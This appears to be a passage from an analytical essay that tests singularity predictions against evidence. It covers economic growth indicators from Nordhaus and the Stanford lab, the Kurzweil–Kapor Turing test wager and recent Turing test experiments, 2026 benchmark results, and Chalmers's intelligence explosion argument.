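The choice of events can strongly affect the result. Suppose a historian, knowing more about recent times, picks one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. If the pattern is extended, infinitely many events fall within the 10 years after the last one, which is hyperbolic growth with a singularity at the present day. A historian who chose events the same way in 1826 would have found a singularity in 1826.

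Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and showing that they formed roughly the same line. This rules out the suspicion that he picked the events to suit himself, but not a bias shared by all the lists, which were all compiled by modern people looking back. He has a better answer to the logistic curve. He argues that each technology follows its own S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one flattens. That describes the history of computing well, but history as a whole has no equivalent of calculations per dollar, and two people could draw up equally plausible lists of events since 1990 to support either curve.

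The law also failed Armstrong's check against alternative histories. Armstrong and colleagues note that it treats biological evolution, technology and computing as examples of one trend. A different asteroid could have moved the early milestones by millions of years, so they are poor evidence about the next twenty years.

Quiggin tested the general claim against everyday life. In 2005, his copy of *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, although he could download shelves of books in minutes. A commenter objected that the delay was legal rather than technological, since a contract with a local publisher or a legal download would have got the book to him much sooner. Quiggin also noted that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and he thought nothing from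 recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. In his view, progress had been very fast in computing and communications and slow nearly everywhere else.

### A singularity dated 13 November 2026

One famous forecast did use a curve that reaches infinity, and its date has now passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They took estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and fitted them to this formula, where t is the year:

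N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The forecast was about human population, not machines, but the growth has the form a mathematical singularity requires, with p just above 2. The proposed explanation was that in most species individuals compete for food, so crowding slows growth, whereas humans cooperate and invent, so a larger population can find ways to support a still larger one.

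The formula gives these values, shown beside rounded estimates from the United Nations:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

In 1975 the world's population was larger than the doomsday forecast had predicted, and it stayed above the forecast curve until the mid-1990s. But the mechanism behind the forecast had already broken down. The growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and was falling because people were having fewer children. It is now below 1%. The change was clear in the growth rate for three decades before the total fell below the curve.

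This forecast was testable because it gave a measure, a formula and a date, and it was wrong. Its failure shows that two thousand years of data and more than thirty years of apparent success are not enough to establish that a hyperbolic trend will last, and that the growth rate is a better early warning of the trend ending than the total. The failure doesn't count against a singularity brought about by machines, which don't depend on birth rates.

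### Nordhaus's seven tests

If computers transform human affairs, the change should appear in economic statistics. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Kurzweil was reluctant in *The Singularity Is Near* to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth. In his 2015 paper, Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as the time when the growth rate passes 20% a year, and worked out what should happen to other statistics before then.

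He starts by observing that cheap computing does not necessarily affect overall growth. Information can't replace food, and making most things also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, buyers shift so strongly towards whatever is getting cheaper that its share of total spending rises. If it is below one, the share falls even though people use more of it. In that case, computing becomes almost free and eventually almost irrelevant, and growth settles at the pace of the slowest-improving inputs.

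With an elasticity above one, growth can explode. In a simulation, Nordhaus held the number of workers constant, improved the productivity of capital by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then exploded after about 70 years. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80, even as workers' share of total income fell towards zero. The commentary *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this model. The acceleration comes entirely from capital making up a growing share of the economy.

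He then compared the model with American data, using one test on consumers' spending and six on production:

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1% a year at most | Negative |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
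| Capital takes a growing share of national income | The share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive, with a singularity around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The amount of capital per unit of output rises rapidly | It fell in every period after 1960 | Negative |
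| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, while the share of computers fell after 1990 | Positive, with a singularity over a century away |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but called the result tentative and suggested that others repeat the tests as new data came in. He chose measures that anyone can look up and said beforehand which direction would support the claim, which few people on either side of the debate have done.

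Productivity statistics may miss the benefits of free digital services, but by Nordhaus's estimates the omission is far too small to hide an explosion in growth. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, has said that nobody has a good way to measure what is happening in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus found that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so most of its benefits should show up in the output of airlines, shops and other ordinary companies. He valued the time Americans spent online for their own purposes in 2015 at about $135 billion. Leaving this out would lower measured productivity growth by about 0.04% a year.

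The two dates a century away deserve less trust. Nordhaus got them by extending recent trends at a steady pace until capital's share reached 80%, but in his model the change speeds up. If the process had begun, a steady extension would date the singularity too late.

### The same tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is a monthly version of this exercise, with 12 indicators. It keeps three of the six on Nordhaus's revised list from 2021 and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because the lab's researchers think the ratio could move either way. It might rise at first if machines multiplied before they raised output, but once growth took off, each machine would produce more and the ratio would fall. If they are right, one of Nordhaus's five negative verdicts in 2015 was weak evidence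 against an approaching singularity.

On 1 July 2026 the results were as follows:

| Verdict | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software compared with research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; total energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
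| Contradictory | None |

The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". To judge an indicator, they estimated its trend up to 2019 and simulated what would have happened if the indicator had stayed flat at its 2010 level. In the table, a value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. A share that had been climbing slowly since the 1990s can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to climb. The notes on both strong indicators describe a continued upward trend of this kind.

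The shares of capital and software are rising but growth is not, much as Nordhaus found. In his model, the early decades of a takeoff would look like this, but the same pattern would appear if companies just kept buying more software.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, was more hopeful at the start of the year. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy continued to grow, so output per worker was higher than previously thought. He wrote that the economy was moving from a phase of investment in AI to a "harvest phase". If the rate lasted, output per worker would double in 26 years instead of 50. That would be a big change for most families, but 2.7% is far below 20% a year, and one year's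 figure is weak evidence about whether growth is accelerating. In July the lab still classed labour productivity as neutral, with no break from recent levels.

### Quiggin and the demand for computing

Ten years before Nordhaus, Quiggin raised the same question from the demand side. He assumed that Moore's law would hold and that computers would improve a thousandfold over twenty years. His 2005 review described two possible outcomes. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then fade to nothing. Or digital technology might take over one part of the economy after another, and each part would then improve as fast as computing does.

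Communications had already gone the second way. By his figures, technical progress in that field ran at 4% or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to about 70% a year around 1990, once people could send messages in digital form. He wrote that a few years of such growth across the whole economy might not be Kurzweil's singularity, but it would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

Whether computing comes to dominate the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for it. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy exactly twice as much, they spend the same as before, and the elasticity is one. If they buy three times as much, computing's share of the economy grows each time the price falls, until it dominates. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, the share shrinks. Steady growth of around 3% a year can continue only if the elasticity stays very close to one. Economists call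 this a knife-edge because a small change in either direction leads to a very different outcome.

In 2005, Quiggin judged that the elasticity was slightly greater than one. He suggested that it might stay near one if most problems become like weather forecasting, where each further improvement of the same size takes many times more computing.

Nordhaus's figures agree with this surprisingly well. The price of computers fell by about 10% a year relative to other consumer goods, and their share of spending grew from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, consistent with an elasticity of 1.25. That is above the threshold for explosive growth, but the effect is very slow at first. At that rate, computers would take about 155 years from 2000 to reach half of all spending. Computers may also be an exception, since his data for 89 categories of consumption show no general tendency for spending shares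 to rise as relative prices fall.

Quiggin reprinted the review in October 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he remarked that it had anticipated nearly all the claims in the current debate about AI and growth, and he compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. That comparison is weaker than his argument about the elasticity of demand, which doesn't show when superhuman AI will arrive. Such AI could arrive soon and still leave much of the economy unchanged for a while.

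Quiggin put the argument to better use a month later in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). The price of AI computation is falling quickly and people are buying far more of it, but it is unclear whether they will buy enough to pay for the data centres. According to Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026, and they risk bankruptcy unless profits rise to match. They are in effect betting that the price elasticity of demand is well above one. Their spending is evidence of what investors expect, but it can't show that those expectations are right.

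Quiggin thinks that superintelligent agents, if they became real, would let AI take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave most others largely unchanged, and most of the investment would be lost. He finds the second outcome a little more plausible at present, and links to a chart by the analyst Paul Kedrosky in which spending on AI computation has levelled off. If prices keep falling while that spending stays flat, the price elasticity of demand is about one. He adds that nobody can tell for sure.

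## Machines surpassing human intelligence, and how anyone would know

Economic statistics can show how much machines are changing the economy. A claim that machines will surpass human intelligence is about ability, which needs a measure of its own, and "surpass" has at least four readings:

| Reading | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| One task | A machine beats the best human at something specific, as IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 |
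| Average | A machine has a higher average score than a human over a list of tasks |
| Every task | No human does better than the machine at any intellectual task, which is what Good required of his ultraintelligent machine |
| Economic output | Machines working without people produce more than people do |

Suppose a person scores 70 on each of five tasks, while a machine scores 100 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. The machine's average is 80, so it surpasses the person on average but not on every task. If the fifth task counts for half of the total, the machine's average drops to 50 and the person is ahead. If a business needs all five tasks done before it can sell anything, the machine alone produces nothing the business can sell. Whether the machine has surpassed the person therefore depends on how "surpass" is defined and on who chooses the weights.

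### A formula for intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes weights that don't depend on anyone's list of tasks. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the environment, such as a game or an exam, gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

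Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

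A made-up example with only three environments shows the effect:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Complex | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0002 | 0.1375 |

A program that specializes in one complex game scores almost nothing, even if it plays that game perfectly. For the same reason, Deep Blue ranks below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

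Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what all the shorter ones do, and there is no general way to tell which of those run forever. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence, since people can check a sequence for many kinds of pattern but can never show that no pattern remains. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are. They made their own estimates by running agents on a sample of randomly generated programs.

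The weights are also open to dispute. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for any reasonable choice, but ten extra bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. When data are missing, several explanations fit equally well, and the evidence gives no reason to favour the simplest.

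The formula is least helpful for comparing machines with humans, because Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They suspected that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

### Could anyone watch it happen?

The measure has a maximum. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer could run, reaches it by always choosing the action with the highest expected reward. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) notes that, at face value, this maximum rules out an intelligence explosion. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player who had learned the perfect strategy could improve only in speed.

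Hutter saw that a change of scale can hide an upper limit on intelligence. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises towards a maximum of 1. If somebody measures 1/(1 − I) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new measure goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play, even though its moves are the same on either scale. This is a version of Walsh's point about scales. Hutter found the original scale more plausible. He doubted that humans are already near the maximum but couldn't rule it out.

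Hutter also asked, "If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?" He imagined a society of simulated minds on a computer that keeps getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up at the same rate, the only change the inhabitants can detect is that the world outside appears to slow down. People outside would see the society speed up, and for a while they could record it and study the recording in slow motion. Eventually they would lose track, and the society might look like random noise to them, as well-compressed data does.

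The puzzle depends on everything inside speeding up together. If only some minds got faster, they would notice the others falling behind. Hutter also accepted that outsiders would see thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence rise, until they could no longer follow. Any test of the claim must therefore be done early, while people and machines can still take the same exam.

### The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor

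Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to seem human. If judges can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing left most of the details open, including how long the conversation should last.

In April 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet. The two men took months to agree on the terms, which *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out:

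1. A committee of three chooses the judges and the human contestants. Each man names one member, and those two choose the third.
2. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial.
3. All the candidates try to seem human, and all of them may invent a life story.
4. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
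5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

These terms settle most of the five questions that one can put to a prediction, and they are much stricter than those of any Turing test that has made the news. However, the rules require at least three trials per session without setting how many the computer must pass. That number could decide the result because, ties aside, a machine that nobody could tell from a human would finish in the bottom half of the ranking about half the time by chance. The rules would also make it hard to find a judge now if read strictly, because they exclude any human whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by an external computer.

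The two men also disagreed about why a machine would pass or fail. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about human experience. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mostly by experience and that much of what they know is tacit and has never been written down. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a university entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because these rely on remembering facts, but he didn't think it could match everything people do with their imagination.

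Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called Kapor's point about books the most compelling. He answered that machines would also learn by talking to people and watching them interact online, and would have bodies in real or virtual reality. Engineers would study the brain in detail to work out how emotions arise. He added that a machine would have to make up its past, and since a false history is harder to defend than a true one, it would "need to surpass native human intelligence" to pass the test. If he was right, the test requires more than human-level intelligence.

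### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. Its designers gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), thirty judges held five-minute conversations, and a program had to fool them more than 30% of the time to pass.

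The pass mark came from a misreading of Turing. His figures of five minutes and 70% correct identifications were part of a forecast of what machines would manage by about 2000, not the standard for passing, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. The judges identified Goostman correctly almost 70% of the time, as the Harvard blog post *No the Turing test has not been passed* (2014) noted, whereas a program that passes should leave them doing no better than chance. One of the judges told the blogger that the five minutes covered two conversations at once.

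People congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) refused to claim victory. He thought that five minutes was short enough for a chatbot to fool naive judges, and that pretending to be a child with poor English in effect restricted the conversation. He also tried Goostman himself. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It asked where he lived several times after he had told it.

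Kurzweil had money and a famous prediction at stake, so his refusal is good evidence that he took the agreed terms seriously. His objection to the time limit follows from those terms, but his objection to the invented boy does not, since the wager allows every candidate to make up a history. He also expected more announcements of this kind. In 2005 he had written that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk the early claims, and that machines would pass the real threshold long before everyone agreed they had.

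### Language models take the test

Large language models changed Turing test results. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. The first results came out in 2025. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time and after five minutes had to say which was the human. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were trying. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new online participants.

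| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

In a three-party Turing test, interrogators who can't tell the machine from the person should choose the machine as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 much more often than that when it was given a persona. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators correctly identified older models as machines more than 90% of the time.

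The result weakens Kapor's main argument. Questions about human experience were among the least effective that interrogators asked, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the models' training data included many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The tacit knowledge that Kapor thought would never appear in books either did appear there or was unnecessary for a short conversation. The result supports Kurzweil's reasoning only a little more. The models passed without anyone reverse-engineering the brain, and they didn't convince interrogators through superior intelligence. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators judged most accurately when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of being human, so a model that answered every question correctly would have revealed that it was a machine.

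The instructions also mattered a great deal. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. Jones and Bergen point out that every program needs instructions of some kind, but a person wouldn't need to be told how to seem human, and the humans in the experiment got no such advice. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these participants might have matched the model if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

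The 15-minute games are the best available evidence on whether Kurzweil would win, and their result is less one-sided than the table suggests. LLaMa's 56% in the short games averages students, who chose it 45% of the time, and online participants, who chose it 65% of the time. The 15-minute games used only online participants, so the fair comparison is a fall from 65% to 56%. That drop could be chance, or it could mean that extra time helps judges. Under the wager, each judge would have two hours with each candidate instead of 15 minutes shared between two. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more, with expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

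Other recent experiments changed the setting but not the length of the conversations. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a human or a bot and identified the bots correctly only 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a machine passed the test in Finnish, in a study for which 66 people registered. Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges who listened to spoken dialogues classified about 73% of them correctly. The wager uses only text, so the computer doesn't have to imitate human speech.

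| | Reading, 2014 | Jones and Bergen | The wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes for two conversations | 5 or 15 minutes for two conversations | 2 hours for each candidate |
| Judges | 30 | Students and paid volunteers | 3, chosen by a committee |
| Pass mark | Fool judges over 30% of the time | Be chosen at least as often as the human | Fool 2 of 3 judges and rank at least level with 2 of 3 humans |
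| Result | Passed | Passed with a persona | Not yet held |

### Where the bet stands

As of December 2026 the bet is still open, and there is no report of an official session. This is weak evidence of what machines can do, because sessions are hard to arrange. Kurzweil may call one at any time, but he would have to find the money for it, and three trials would take 72 hours of interviews. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

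The rules favour Kurzweil in one respect, because he wins as soon as any computer passes, while Kapor can win only after the last session of 2029. A machine with a modest chance of passing each session would have a better chance of passing at least one of several.

La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, published in May 2026, reports that Kurzweil still predicts 2029 and thinks the date might prove conservative. Forecasters agree that he will probably win. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast for the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) was 85% in October 2025. Metaculus also asks when an AI will first pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges who are trying to catch it. The median answer at that time was May 2029, seven months before the end of the year Kurzweil predicted.

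### Mathematics and benchmarks in 2026

Conversation is only one way to compare people with machines, and the most impressive results of 2026 came from tests of knowledge and reasoning. In three cases, the problems predated the machine that succeeded on them.

If surpassing human intelligence means outdoing people at a single task, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI, is about as strong as evidence gets, because no mathematician had solved the problem in 167 years. It is less clear whether Claude alone surpassed them. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a mathematician working with a machine surpassed all mathematicians working without one, which Vinge would have counted, at least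 in part, as amplified human intelligence.

A result gives a better idea of general ability when the number of attempts is known. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, across more areas than any human mathematician could, but failed on the other 91% or so.

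ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. It resembles a finite sample of Legg and Hutter's environments, although its designers chose puzzles that people find manageable. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize had confirmed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for the company's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

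Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

These results meet some definitions of "surpass" but not others. Machines have surpassed humans at particular tasks, including one of the most famous in mathematics. Whether they surpass humans on average depends on which humans they are compared with. Fable 5.2 can almost certainly answer more of Humanity's Last Exam than any one person could, but a panel of the specialists who wrote the questions should do better than 74%. Machines don't yet surpass humans at every task. People can solve all of the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and Fable 5.2 can't, though that may change soon given how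 quickly the scores have risen. In the economy, people still do most of the work, and in July the Stanford lab found no break in labour productivity.

### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Kurzweil made this complaint in a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits. He said that once people master an area of AI, they stop counting it as AI, just as a magic trick stops being magic when you know how it's done. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* fits his description. It called for a new benchmark in September 2026, four months after Jones and Bergen published.

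Changing a test after a machine passes it can be reasonable. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so it was sensible to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen similarly think their own experiment measures how human a machine seems more than how intelligent it is, and the questions that interrogators asked are evidence for this. They also point out that critics objected to Turing's test long before any machine passed it, because people too readily see a mind in simple programs.

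A sceptic's earlier statements therefore matter. Kapor wrote in 2002 that a computer might do very well on an entrance exam without being able to pass for human, so he can dismiss high scores on Humanity's Last Exam without changing his position. He would find it much harder to dismiss a machine that passed the two-hour interviews.

Another sceptic, the psychologist Gary Marcus, also committed himself in advance, by offering Elon Musk a bet on whether AI would reach human-level generality by 2029 (Marcus and Wadhwa 2022). The bet listed five tasks, and other backers raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. One task is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof came in such a form, and so did about 45% of OpenAI's papers in October, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November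 2026). Neither result strictly meets the condition, because the machines were writing up their own new proofs and "arbitrary" means any proof that a judge might pick. Marcus would be entitled to insist on the wording, but anyone who chose that task in 2022 because it seemed far out of reach should be surprised by the progress since then.

Enthusiasts have the opposite habit of choosing the measure once they know the result. The organisers at Reading set their pass mark before the contest, but they took it from Turing's forecast, and their winner would have failed his actual standard. A company would be doing something similar if it reported 100% on an adapted setup and left out 70.3% on the standard one, so it helps that ARC Prize gives both figures. Even careful researchers have to choose what to test. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting their data, which rules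 out changing the pass mark afterwards, but they had already tried five prompts and seven models in an earlier study and kept the combinations that worked best. That is a fair way to find out whether any machine can pass, but it exaggerates how well a typical one would do.

Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules of their wager only if they both agree, and only because a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to what Turing intended. The last reason is the most open to interpretation. If a computer passes in 2029 by posing as a shy teenager who doesn't know much, Kapor may well feel that Turing had something else in mind, but he would need Kurzweil's agreement to change the rules.

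## The intelligence explosion as a conditional claim

Good's claim about an intelligence explosion concerns machines that can design things, which a machine need not be able to do to pass for human in conversation. In the 1965 passage that Walsh quotes, Good wrote that once a machine surpassed everyone at design too, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

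This argument is conditional, because it describes what would follow if somebody built the machine. Good also predicted that someone would more probably than not build it in the twentieth century, but nobody did. This is only weak evidence that he misjudged how difficult the machine would be to build, since "more probable than not" could mean a probability of just 55%. It isn't evidence against the conditional claim, because the condition hasn't been met.

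Nobody can fully test Good's claim until a machine surpasses everyone at everything. The mechanism behind it is easier to test, because machines can do some of the work of designing machines long before they can do all of it, and people can check whether their contribution speeds up progress.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers turned Good's argument into three premises, each saying that machines of a certain ability will exist:

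| Step | What has to exist | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A machine at least as intelligent as an average person | Within centuries |
| AI+ | A machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person | Within decades of AI |
| AI++ | A machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse | Within decades of AI+, or perhaps years |

The step from AI to AI+ depends on people building AI by a method they can keep improving, such as machine learning. The explosion occurs in the step from AI+ to AI++. A machine more intelligent than any person will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. For these steps to produce a large increase in intelligence, each gain in intelligence has to bring a roughly proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers stated this assumption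 explicitly, and it is the weakest point of the argument. His time limits are also very loose. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) took them to mean that superintelligence is likely, but not within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. His examples include disasters such as nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention.

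The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, criticized it in an article published by the think tank IEET. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that the exception covers anything that may get in the way. If the exception were that wide, Chalmers would be claiming only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the published paper, which gives rough definitions and lists only defeaters that would prevent the ability from being used without removing it. Suppose that no war, ban or shortage occurs, and thousands of AI+ machines spend fifty years designing their successors, but each generation is only very slightly better than the last. Chalmers's premise about AI++ would then be false, because none of his defeaters would have occurred. He discussed diminishing returns separately,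 as an obstacle in the problem itself. In his reply to critics, Chalmers (2012) again described the defeaters as specific conditions.

In practice, people will argue about whether a defeater caused a disappointing result. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the delay. If progress slows in 2027, a believer in the explosion could blame these measures, but a six-week delay can't explain a result that comes five years late. Anyone who appeals to a defeater should therefore have to show that it was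 big enough to explain the shortfall.

### How much harder each improvement gets

Chalmers's example of computers that design computers, in which infinitely many doublings of speed fit into four years, assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If later doublings take more work, the outcome depends on how fast the work grows:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Years for the first four doublings | Years for ten doublings | Eventual result |
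|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 | Infinitely many doublings within 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 | Infinitely many within 8 years |
| 1.8 times as much | 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 | 13 | Infinitely many within 20 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | Exponential growth |
| 2.5 times as much | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | 67 | Ever slower growth |

In every row, the designers get twice as fast with each doubling. If a doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last one, they finish it in three quarters of the time, and the process speeds up. If it takes twice as much work, the pace stays constant, and if it takes 2.5 times as much, the process slows down. These differences compound over the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold improvement, so a small difference in difficulty can determine whether that improvement takes four years or a lifetime.

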